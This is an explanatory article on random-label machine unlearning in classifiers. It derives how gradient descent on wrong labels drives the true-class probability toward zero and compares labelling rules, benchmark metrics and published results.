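# Why random-label unlearning drives the true-class probability toward zero

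## What random-label unlearning does and what it is compared with

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Random-label unlearning is one of the simplest ways to attempt this. The model's owner replaces the correct labels of those examples with wrong ones and trains the model for a little longer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, but the same mathematics applies to any model that chooses among classes. The method takes little computation and usually lowers the model's performance on the chosen examples. It is harder to say whether performance falls to the right level, which depends on the standard of comparison.

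### Why retraining is the standard

The most common reason for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a business erase their personal data. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, argued that deleting the stored records does not protect these people, because a model trained on the records can still leak their contents. For example, an attacker might learn that someone's record was used to train a model of bankruptcy risk, and infer that person's financial history. Model owners may also want to remove erroneous examples that hurt performance or data that introduce biases, as Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) mention in *Deep Unlearn*.

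The surest way to remove the influence of unwanted training examples is to train a new model without them. These examples are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The retrained model starts from fresh random weights and is trained only on the retain set, so the forget set does not affect it. Researchers therefore treat it as the standard that every method using less computation should match.

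Retraining takes about as much computation as the original training did, and it must be repeated for each new request. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Retraining without a random tenth of the training data took 43.29 minutes, while random-label unlearning took 2.64 minutes. An owner can reduce the computation by splitting the data in advance and training a separate model on each part, so that each request requires retraining only some of the models. But the owner must plan this before the first training run, so it does not help with a model already in use.

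A retrained model can still classify much of the forget set correctly. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed a hundred images of one class and retrained. The retrained models misclassified only 15.3% of the removed images on a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% on CIFAR-10, because they could still learn the class from its remaining images. When they removed every image of a class, the retrained model misclassified all of them, because it had no examples of that class to learn from. Zero accuracy on the forget set is therefore the correct target when removing a whole class, but usually the wrong one when removing scattered examples.

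### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier gives each class $j$ a raw score, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A model with three classes, cat, dog and horse, might assign a photograph of a cat logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

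Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. With the label "cat", the loss is 0.17. Changing the label to "dog" raises the loss to 2.17, and changing it to "horse" raises it to 3.17, because the loss then depends on a different class's probability, although the model's output is unchanged. Here $c$ is the original, correct class, $c'$ is the substitute label, and $p_c$ is the true-class probability, which is 0.844 in this example. Because the probabilities sum to one, the model can reduce its loss on the label "dog" to 0.17 only by giving "dog" a probability of 0.844, which leaves at most 0.156 for "cat".

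Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, a program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A full pass through the data is an epoch.

### The procedure

Random-label unlearning needs no machinery beyond this.

1. For every forget-set example $(x, c)$, draw a wrong label $c'$ at random and put it in place of $c$.
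2. Start from the weights of the original model and run gradient descent on the relabelled examples.
3. Optionally, mix in retain-set examples with their correct labels, so that the model does not lose what it should keep.
4. Stop after a chosen number of epochs.

With the optional step included, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,c)\in D_f} -\log p_{c'}(x) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} -\log p_{y}(x)$$

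where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, and $\alpha$ the weight on keeping the retained knowledge. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the version that uses the forget set alone. Published versions also differ in how they draw $c'$: some exclude the true class, some do not, and some draw afresh at every epoch.

In the last step, someone has to choose the number of epochs and the step size. According to *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026), a single extra epoch of relabelling or gradient ascent can turn a model that has forgotten too little into one that has collapsed. (Gradient ascent is unlearning by raising the original loss on the forget set.) Benchmarks can make the choice look easier than it is. Cadet and colleagues searched 300 combinations of settings for each method and scored them partly by how close the accuracies came to those of a retrained model. An owner who uses unlearning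 to avoid retraining has no such model to tune against.

### Where the method comes from

Random labelling entered this literature as one of four simple baselines that Golatkar and colleagues compared with their own method, which adds carefully shaped noise to the weights to erase information. For this baseline, they redrew the labels of the forget-set images at random and fine-tuned the model on all the data. The model then relearned the forgotten images very quickly, which they took as a sign that little information had left the weights. Its predictions on those images were also close to pure guessing, whereas a retrained model is only somewhat less confident than the original. They called this a Streisand effect because the attempt to hide the images made them more noticeable.

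Graves and colleagues adopted relabelling as a method in its own right. They use "unlearning" for relabelling with random incorrect labels, and "amnesiac unlearning" for a separate technique that stores the weight changes from each training batch and later subtracts those from batches that contained the unwanted data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of five unlearning strategies, nonetheless describes random labelling as following the "Amnesiac paradigm". To remove individual examples, Graves and colleagues deleted them and inserted a few copies of each with wrong labels. An attack that tries to recognise training examples recognised 97% of the targeted examples before unlearning and none after one epoch on the relabelled data. They compared relabelling with "naive retraining", which appears to have meant continuing to train the old model without the data, since its results start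 from the original model's. This was not the retrained model defined above, so the experiment shows that relabelling changes the outputs quickly, but not whether it changes them by the right amount.

SalUn (saliency unlearning), by Fan and colleagues, is the best-known method derived from random-label unlearning. It first computes the gradient of the original loss on the forget set and marks the weights where the gradient is largest, by default the top half. It then runs random-label unlearning with the retain set mixed in, but updates only the marked weights. This assumes that some weights matter more than others to what the model should forget. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by replacing the selected half with a random half, or with all the weights, and keeping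 everything else fixed. In their experiments on removing whole classes, the three versions left statistically equivalent amounts of class information in the network's internal features. This suggests that the random-label loss deserves as much study as the choice of weights, although it does not settle how much the selection helps when the forget set is scattered examples rather than a whole class.

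Relabelling remains a standard baseline in 2026. Tang and colleagues list it as one of the four dominant families of approximate methods. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) compare their own technique with relabelling and also build on it. Cadet and colleagues warn that beating relabelling proves little, since its performance was inconsistent across datasets in their benchmark of 18 methods.

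### Too much forgetting and too little

The most direct way to compare an unlearned model with the retrained model is one example at a time. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares $p_c$ under the unlearned model with its value $p_c^*$ under the retrained model, allowing a small tolerance $\tau$. Over-forgetting means $p_c < p_c^* - \tau$, and under-forgetting means $p_c > p_c^* + \tau$. Suppose a model retrained without the cat photograph still gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, and the tolerance is 0.05. An unlearned model has under-forgotten the photograph if it gives "cat" 0.80 and over-forgotten it if it gives 0.20. Some tolerance is sensible because two retraining runs with different random starting weights will not agree exactly.

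Papers more often report averages over whole sets of data. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still classifies correctly, and some papers report its complement as "unlearning accuracy". Retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set, and test accuracy is the share for examples that neither the original nor the retrained model was trained on.

Membership inference is a fourth measure. In the common version, described by Yoo and colleagues, researchers train a small classifier to tell retain-set examples from test examples using the model's outputs, such as its confidence, and then apply it to the forget set. The figure that Fan and colleagues report in their tables is best read as the percentage of the forget set that the attack classifies as unseen data. In a stronger variant that takes much more compute, researchers train many models, some with a given example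 and some without it, and check which group the unlearned model's output resembles.

The average gap is the mean of the four measures' absolute differences from the retrained model, in percentage points. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses retraining as the reference and reports the same four measures. The table gives Fan and colleagues' results for removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, with unlearning accuracy converted to forget accuracy.

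| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership inference (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Random-label | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |

Random-label unlearning comes close to retraining on accuracy here. Nearly all of its average gap comes from membership inference, where the attack classified 37% of the forgotten examples as unseen, against 13% for the retrained model. Gradient ascent has a smaller average gap, even though its forget accuracy stayed above 99%, which means it had hardly forgotten anything. A method can therefore score fairly well by doing very little, and the average gap doesn't show whether a method's results were above or below the retrained model's.

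Low forget accuracy does not by itself show that unlearning succeeded. Yoo and colleagues removed 3,000 random examples, the forget set, from each of several image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the forget set classified 92.55% of it correctly, close to its 92.13% on test data, as expected, since it had trained on neither. Random-label unlearning brought forget accuracy down to 80.64%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, forget accuracy was 76.15% for the retrained model and 48.70% for random-label unlearning, which also lowered test accuracy by about eleven points. Across the four combinations of dataset and network, random-label unlearning had the lowest forget accuracy of all the methods and the worst combined score for closeness to the retrained model.

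Forget accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. It depends only on whether the true class ranks first, so $p_c$ may drop from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing it. Over-forgotten and under-forgotten examples may also cancel out in the average. The true-class probability of each example is a finer measure, and the following sections examine the argument about it.

Yu and colleagues make that argument in a short proof that uses random-label unlearning as its example and assumes the method can use only the forget set. They argue that gradient descent on the substitute label keeps pushing $p_c$ toward zero, and that the push is stronger when the model is more confident in the true class, because the gradient with respect to that class's logit equals $p_c$. They conclude that over-forgetting is likely, because nothing in the process stops the fall at the level a retrained model would give.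 They also claim that other gradient-based unlearning methods behave the same way, since in their view the methods differ mainly in how they compute the gradient that drives the forgetting.

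## The gradient on a single relabelled example

Yu and colleagues write that relabelling "continuously pushes" the true-class probability toward zero, and that the larger gradient on a confident example accelerates the fall. We can check both claims with calculus. The probability does fall steadily for any example the model initially classifies correctly. The claim about acceleration is true of the logit but not of the probability.

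The calculation relies on the simplifying assumption that gradient descent changes the logits directly, whereas a real network changes them only through weights shared by all examples. It also assumes that the substitute label $c'$ stays the same throughout the run. Redrawing the label at every step changes the result. Dolgova and Stich (2026) show in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that a two-class linear model whose labels are redrawn with equal chances drifts, on average, to a logit of zero, which means a probability of one half.

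### The gradient on each logit

Putting the softmax formula into the loss on the relabelled example splits it into two terms:

$$L = -\log p_{c'} = -z_{c'} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The term $-z_{c'}$ involves one logit only. Its derivative is $-1$ with respect to $z_{c'}$ and zero with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the remaining term with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$ again. Adding the two gives the logit gradient:

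$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_c & \text{for the true class } c \\ p_{c'} - 1 & \text{for the substitute label } c' \\ p_j & \text{for every other class } j \end{cases}$$

In their ICLR 2026 proof, Yu and colleagues give the gradient for $c$ and $c'$ but omit it for the remaining classes. The omission doesn't change the gradient on the true-class logit, but the remaining classes affect how the true-class probability changes.

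Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the true-class logit falls in proportion to $p_c$, the substitute's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_{c'}$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. The entries of the gradient sum to zero, so the rise in the substitute's logit equals the total fall in the others.

Ordinary training uses the same formula with the true class in place of the substitute. If the model has learned an example well and gives its true class a probability of 0.95, the gradient on the true-class logit under the correct label is $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, so the example barely affects training any more. Changing the label makes that gradient $+0.95$, which is close to the maximum for cross-entropy because no entry can exceed 1 in magnitude.

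### Five steps with ten classes

For example, a ten-class model might give the true class a probability of 0.95, the substitute label 0.005, and the other eight classes equal shares of the remaining 0.045. The gradient with respect to the logits is then 0.95 for the true class, $-0.995$ for the substitute and about 0.0056 for each of the other eight. A step of size 1 subtracts these values from the logits, which multiplies the true class's exponential by $e^{-0.95}$, or 0.387, and the substitute's by $e^{0.995}$, or 2.70. After dividing by the new total, $p_c$ is about 0.86.

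The table follows the same example through five such steps.

| Steps taken | $p_c$, also the gradient on its logit | $p_{c'}$ | Other eight classes together | Fall in $p_c$ at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.209 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.220 | 0.611 | 0.170 | 0.078 |
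| 5 | 0.142 | 0.725 | 0.134 | |

The gradient on the true-class logit is largest at the start and shrinks at every step, but the drop in $p_c$ per step is small at first, more than triples by the third step, and then shrinks.

Gradient descent lowers the logits of the eight bystander classes at every step, yet their combined probability rises from 0.045 to 0.209 before it starts to fall. Their logits drop far more slowly than the true class's, so they gain part of the probability that the true class loses. A class's probability depends on how its logit moves relative to the others, so the sign of its own gradient does not determine whether that probability rises or falls.

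### From the logits to the probability

Yu and colleagues' calculation stops at the logits. The rest, worked out here, needs the derivative of the softmax, $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses this standard formula in the same way, to find how gradient steps shift a set of softmax weights.

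It is easiest to imagine very small steps, so that the logits move continuously. Let $t$ be the sum of the step sizes so far: a hundred steps of size 0.01 make $t = 1$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = p_c\left(\frac{dz_c}{dt} - \sum_k p_k \frac{dz_k}{dt}\right)$$

The bracket compares the speed of the true-class logit with the average speed of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The true-class logit moves at $-p_c$. Every class contributes $-p_k^2$ to the average, and the substitute contributes an extra $p_{c'}$. Hence

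$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = p_c\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - p_c - p_{c'}\right)$$

Biologists call equations of this form replicator equations. A species' share of a population grows when its fitness exceeds the population average, and here the rate at which a class's logit changes corresponds to fitness. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025), which models how connections between neurons strengthen, derives a replicator equation with the same sum of squares but the opposite sign on the class's own probability. In that model, the largest share keeps growing. Relabelling has the opposite effect on every class except the substitute, because the logits of the most probable classes fall fastest.

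### Whether the probability always falls

By the equation, $p_c$ falls whenever $\sum_k p_k^2$ is smaller than $p_c + p_{c'}$. If the true class has the highest probability, this is certain. Replacing one factor in each square by the largest probability can only increase the sum, so

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le p_c \sum_k p_k = p_c < p_c + p_{c'}$$

The true-class probability $p_c$ therefore falls whenever no other class has a higher probability, which is always the case when $p_c$ is at least one half. By the same reasoning, it also falls when the substitute label ranks first. It can rise only when some third class ranks first.

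The true-class probability $p_c$ can rise at first even though its logit falls. Suppose the model gives the true class 0.10, the substitute 0.05 and a third class 0.85. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.735, so $p_c$ changes at a rate of $0.10 \times (0.735 - 0.15)$, or about $+0.06$. The true-class logit falls at a rate of 0.10, while the third class's logit falls at 0.85, and much of the probability lost by the third class goes to the true class. With steps of size 1, $p_c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.155, then falls to 0.140 and 0.101, and drops below its starting value only at the fourth step.

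So the word "continuously" is too strong for examples that the original model gets wrong. Well-trained image classifiers have few of these in their training data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 1.2% of its training images after 100 epochs and none after 2,000. The exception could matter more when an owner wants to remove erroneous data. If a picture of a dog was mislabelled "cat" and the model never memorised that label, relabelling the picture "horse" would at first raise the probability the model assigns to "cat".

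If the example starts out correctly classified, $p_c$ falls throughout continuous descent. It could rise temporarily only if a third class $k$ overtook the true class, which cannot happen. The lead of the true-class logit over that of $k$ changes at the rate $-(p_c - p_k)$. This rate goes to zero as the lead does, so the lead shrinks but never reverses. Only the substitute label can overtake the true class. The same holds for discrete steps of size $\eta \le 2$, because one step reduces the lead, $\ln(p_c/p_k)$, by $\eta(p_c - p_k)$, which is always less than the lead itself.

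The end point does not depend on where the example starts. The same calculation for the substitute label gives

$$\frac{dp_{c'}}{dt} = p_{c'}\left(1 - 2p_{c'} + \sum_k p_k^2\right) \ge p_{c'}(1 - p_{c'})^2$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $p_{c'}$ is below 1, so the substitute's probability keeps rising toward 1 and the probabilities of the other classes approach zero. Even in the three-class example, $p_c$ goes to zero after its early rise. Yu and colleagues are therefore right that the true-class probability eventually approaches zero, provided that the label stays fixed and nothing else constrains the logits.

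### Confidence and speed

Two classes make the relation between confidence and speed easiest to see. Write $p$ for the true-class probability, so that the substitute has $1 - p$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2p^2(1 - p)$$

The gradient on the true-class logit is $p$, the probability the model assigns to the true class, so it is greatest when the model is certain of that class. This probability changes fastest at $p = 2/3$ and very slowly near 0 and 1.

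| $p$ | Gradient on the true-class logit | Speed at which $p$ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.296 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

When the true-class probability $p$ is 0.99, the gradient on the logit is nearly twice as large as at 0.50, but $p$ falls less than a tenth as fast because softmax flattens out near certainty. The probability depends on the gap between the two logits, and lowering that gap by 1 takes $p$ from 0.99 to only 0.973, but from 0.73 to 0.50. A confident example starts with a wide gap, so most of the early updates narrow the gap with little effect on $p$.

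The claim that the gradient is "larger when the model is more confident" is therefore correct, and it explains why relabelling acts at full strength on well-learned examples. But it does not imply that the true-class probability falls fastest on those examples. Early in a run, the fall speeds up as confidence drops, even though the gradient is shrinking. In the two-class case, it speeds up until the probability reaches 2/3.

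Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, makes a similar inference about a different method. CE-U (cross entropy unlearning) is a loss for language models, which choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) much as a classifier chooses a class. Its target gives the true token zero probability and, rather than using one substitute label, shares the rest among the other tokens in the proportions the model already gives them. The gradient on the true token's logit is again its probability. Yang writes that a large gradient forces an overconfident model to reduce its confidence rapidly. With only two classes, CE-U and relabelling are the same loss, so the table applies to both, and at 0.99 the probability falls by only about 0.02 per unit of $t$. Yang is comparing CE-U with gradient ascent, and relabelling is certainly fast by that standard, because the gradient ascent update to that logit is proportional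 to $1 - p_c$ and almost vanishes at high confidence.

Reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of labels, offers another comparison. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) recounts that when a program picks among actions with a softmax, the usual training method, policy gradient, can need exponential time to leave a wrong action that the program picks almost every time. Policy gradient multiplies the push on an action's logit by that action's own probability, so a better action that the program hardly ever picks receives almost no push.

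Relabelling would be much slower on confident examples if the owner maximised $p_{c'}$ itself instead of its logarithm. With two classes, the true-class probability $p$ would fall at a speed of $2p^2(1-p)^2$, which at $p = 0.99$ is a hundred times slower than with the logarithm. Going from 0.99 to 0.50 would take 54 units of $t$ instead of 2.8. Relabelling works on confident examples because the logarithm keeps the gradient on the substitute's logit near its maximum even when the substitute starts with almost no probability.

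### How long the fall takes

The two-class equation has an exact solution. Let $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the gap between the two logits. Gradient descent lowers the true-class logit at rate $p$ and raises the substitute's logit at the same rate, so $u$ falls at rate $2p$. Since $1/p = 1 + e^{-u}$, separating the variables gives

$$(1 + e^{-u})\,du = -2\,dt$$

Integrating both sides and writing the result in terms of $p$ gives

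$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} = \text{constant} - 2t$$

The quantity on the left falls at a constant rate of 2, so the time $p$ takes to fall from one value to another is half the difference between the quantity's values at those two points. The quantity is $4.595 - 1.010 = 3.585$ at $p = 0.99$ and $-2$ at $p = 0.50$, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.50 takes $5.585/2$, or about 2.8 units of time.

| True-class probability reached, starting from 0.99 | Time $t$ |
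|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 505 |

This solution predates machine unlearning. In *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) wanted to give one example the weight of $h$ copies without training on it $h$ times. They worked out where a linear model ends up after many tiny gradient steps on one example. For the two-class logistic loss, they found a closed form using the Lambert $W$ function, defined by $W(x)e^{W(x)} = x$. In the notation used here, it is $p = 1/(1 + W(e^{2t + C}))$, where the starting probability fixes $C$. *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) reaches the same algebra in a study of training spread over several machines.

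Karampatziakis and Langford also warn that multiplying the gradient by $h$ is not the same as taking $h$ steps, because the gradient changes along the way. For relabelling, two owners whose step sizes add up to the same total can therefore end at quite different probabilities. Starting from 0.99, many tiny steps adding up to 3 bring $p$ down to 0.45. A single step of size 3 brings it down to 0.21, because it uses the initial gradient, the largest of the run, for the whole step.

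In Karampatziakis and Langford's linear model, $t$ corresponds to the number of copies of the example, times the step size, times the squared length of the example's feature vector (the list of numbers that represents it), so one unit of $t$ isn't an epoch. Yu and colleagues ran the unlearning methods they compared for 10 to 20 epochs, so each forget-set example got only that many updates. Whether this takes an example past $t = 8$ depends on its features and the step size.

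Higher initial confidence delays the fall but does little to prevent it. Starting from 0.999 adds only 1.15 units to the distance, and each additional nine in the starting probability adds the same amount. An example that the model has learned thoroughly keeps a high $p_c$ for a while, then drops through the middle range about as quickly as any other. An owner who checks the probability early in the run could easily conclude that the method isn't working.

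A retrained model may well put the example in the middle range. In the earlier illustration, a retrained model gave a cat photograph 0.70, with a tolerance of 0.05. On the two-class solution, starting from 0.99, $p$ falls to 0.75 at $t = 1.91$ and to 0.65 at $t = 2.25$. It falls at almost its greatest speed in this band because 0.70 is close to 2/3. Nothing in the equation changes at 0.70, which supports Yu and colleagues' statement that the process has no proper stopping condition. The owner would have to stop within an interval about a third of a unit long, and a run with steps of size 1 could skip it entirely.

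### The slow approach to zero

Once $p$ is small, the term $1/p$ dominates the solution, so $p$ is roughly $1/(2t)$. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. The probability never reaches zero, because a softmax gives every class a positive probability when the logits are finite.

This tail is slow because softmax changes a small probability $p$ at a rate proportional to $p$ for a given push on the logit, and that push is also proportional to $p$, so $p$ shrinks at a rate of about $2p^2$. In the neuron model mentioned above, a small share shrinks at a rate proportional to $p$ alone, so it decays exponentially. Adding more classes does not change the form of the tail for relabelling. The lower bound on the substitute's speed implies that all the other classes together eventually hold no more than about $1/t$ of the probability.

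Ordinary training behaves the same way on separable data, meaning data whose labels a linear model can fit without error. A single relabelled example is always separable. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small constant step size on separable data reduces the loss in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ counts the steps, while the weights grow like $\log t$. The weights keep growing because no finite set of weights minimises the loss. Late in the run, the relabelled example's loss, $-\log(1 - p)$, is almost equal to $p$ and also falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the gap between its logits grows like $\ln(2t)$. Soudry and colleagues extended the result on the weights to cross-entropy with many classes, for almost all separable datasets.

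It is less clear how closely a deep network follows this rate. In the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues, the training loss fell from 0.1 at epoch 50 to 0.00003 at epoch 4,000. They describe the decay as roughly $1/t$, which would have reduced the loss about 80-fold over that period, but it fell about 3,300-fold. The theorem covers linear models, so it doesn't guarantee this rate for a network whose layers all change at once.

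The step size matters even more. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, compared how many steps different step-size schedules need to reduce the loss on separable two-class data to a target $\epsilon$. The table gives their comparison and a later result for large constant steps. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the data separate. The first two rows leave out logarithmic factors.

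| Step size | Steps needed to reach loss $\epsilon$, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Small and constant | $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ |
| Large and constant, earlier analysis | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt{\epsilon})$ |
| Large and constant, Gong and Li | a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Small, growing as the loss falls | $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma^2$ |
| Large, growing as the loss falls | $1/\gamma^2$ |

The slow tail depends on using small constant steps. If the owner instead divides the step size by the current loss, this cancels the shrinking of the gradient. The logit gap for the relabelled example then falls at a steady rate late in the run, and $p$ decays exponentially. Reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 451 units of $t$ with constant steps but only about 1.2 with scaled steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, may have some of the same effect.

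Large constant steps can also shorten the tail. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that a constant step of size $1/\epsilon$ reaches the target loss $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, although the loss may go up and down at first. The power depends on the margin and on how many independent directions the data span. When the margin is wide enough, all the examples push the weights in compatible directions, so one sufficiently large step reaches the target loss.

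For a single relabelled example whose true-class probability $p_c$ starts at 0.50, one step of size 7 lowers the logit gap by 7 and leaves $p_c$ at 0.0009. Tiny steps would need step sizes totalling about 550 to get as low. No owner would choose such a large step for a whole network, because the weights are shared and the change would disturb every other prediction. But the comparison shows that the slowdown as $p_c$ nears zero can't be relied on to prevent over-forgetting. Even with small steps, $p_c$ is already below 0.10 by the time its fall becomes very slow, whereas a model retrained without the cat photograph would still have given the true class 0.70.

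## How the choice of wrong label sets the end point

The derivation above, which shows the true-class probability falling toward zero, assumes that each example keeps one wrong label for the whole run. Other ways of drawing the label can lead to a different end point, and the same formula gives the end point in each case.

### The general rule

Instead of a single label, let the target be a distribution $q$ that gives each class $j$ a share $q_j$, with the shares adding up to one. The cross-entropy against this target is

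$$L = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j = -\sum_j q_j z_j + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

When the substitute label has the whole share, the gradient is the same as in the previous section. Gradient descent lowers the logit of any class that has more probability than its share and raises the logit of any class that has less. The loss is convex in the logits, so small steps make the probabilities converge to $p = q$ if nothing else constrains the logits. The probability of a class with a share of zero approaches zero but never reaches it. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of $q$, which is zero for a single label and grows as the target spreads out.

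The formula also covers labels that change during the run. If the program draws class $j$ with probability $q_j$ at each step, the gradient on that class's logit is $p_j - 1$ when the class is drawn and $p_j$ otherwise. The average gradient over draws is therefore $p_j - q_j$, exactly the gradient that a fixed target $q$ would give.

### Four labelling rules

With $C$ classes, four rules go by the name of random labelling.

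| Labelling rule | Average gradient on the true-class logit | Where $p_c$ ends | Where the rest of the probability goes | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, drawn once | $p_c$ | 0 | One arbitrary class | 0 |
| Wrong label, redrawn each epoch | $p_c$ | 0 | Evenly over the $C-1$ wrong classes | $\log(C-1)$ |
| Any label, redrawn each epoch | $p_c - 1/C$ | $1/C$ | Evenly over the wrong classes | $\log C$ |
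| Any label, drawn once | $p_c$, or $p_c - 1$ for 1 example in $C$ | 0, or 1 for 1 example in $C$ | One arbitrary class | 0 |

Drawing the wrong label once leaves the model confident in a class unrelated to the picture. Redrawing it each epoch also sends $p_c$ to zero, but the labels favor no single class, so the model ends up undecided among the wrong classes. The fall is also slower. If the wrong classes share their probability equally, $p_c$ falls at a speed of $\frac{C}{C-1}\,p_c^2(1-p_c)$. For ten classes this is just over half the two-class speed, and going from 0.99 to 0.50 takes 5.0 units of $t$ instead of 2.8.

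The training loss can show whether a program redraws the wrong labels each epoch or keeps them fixed. If it redraws them, the average loss on the forget set cannot go below $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ for ten classes or $\log 99 \approx 4.60$ for a hundred. If the loss falls well below that level, the model must be fitting fixed labels.

When the draw includes the true class, $p_c$ settles above zero, at 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. If it starts below this level, it rises to it. Near the end, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially, by a factor of $e$ every $C$ units of $t$, whereas a fixed wrong label produces a slower tail.

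When the program draws labels once from all classes, about one example in $C$ draws its own correct label, and the model is then trained to keep it. In a forget set of 3,000 images, that is about 300 images with ten classes and 30 with a hundred. The mean of $p_c$ over the forget set doesn't show this, because it tends to $1/C$ whether the program draws once or redraws. With ten classes, redrawing brings $p_c$ to 0.1 for every example, while drawing once brings it near 0 for nine-tenths of them and near 1 for the rest.

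The next table follows a ten-class example that starts at $p_c = 0.95$, using steps of size 1 along the average gradient.

| Labelling rule | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, drawn once | 0.142 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Wrong label, redrawn | 0.291 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Any label, redrawn | 0.365 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

After five steps, the two redrawing rules still give similar true-class probabilities, although their end points differ. Early in the run, including the true class in the draw only reduces the push on its logit from 0.95 to 0.85.

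### Which papers use which rule

Yu and colleagues draw each wrong label once, both in their proof and in their algorithm, which builds the relabelled forget set before the first epoch. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) also draw each label once in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, a study of unlearning on energy-saving chips. Habbati and colleagues also draw evenly from the wrong classes. Their formula doesn't specify whether they redraw the labels, but $p_c$ tends to zero either way.

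Cadet and colleagues include the true class. They call the method "successive random labels" and redraw each label from all $C$ classes at every epoch. Another method in their benchmark, which won a 2023 unlearning competition, begins by training the outputs on the forget set directly toward the uniform distribution. This step has the same end point but uses no random draws.

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, describe labels "randomly flipped in each epoch" and say that the method aims at random guessing. These descriptions are consistent only if the random choice of label can include the true one. Their theory covers two classes, so each example has only one wrong label. A model always trained on that label would become confidently wrong about the example, but to end up guessing it would need to see the true label half the time.

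The two papers usually credited with the method do not settle the matter. Tang and Khanna credit Graves and colleagues, whose paper does not mention redrawing labels. To remove a whole class, Graves and colleagues give each example one randomly selected incorrect label. To remove scattered examples, they make a few relabelled copies of each, which amounts to a mixture of the rules above. If three copies carry three different labels, the target gives each of those labels probability $1/3$, so $p_c$ still tends to zero and the loss cannot fall below $\log 3$. *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (2023) similarly trains on each deleted example several times in sequence, with a different wrong label each time.

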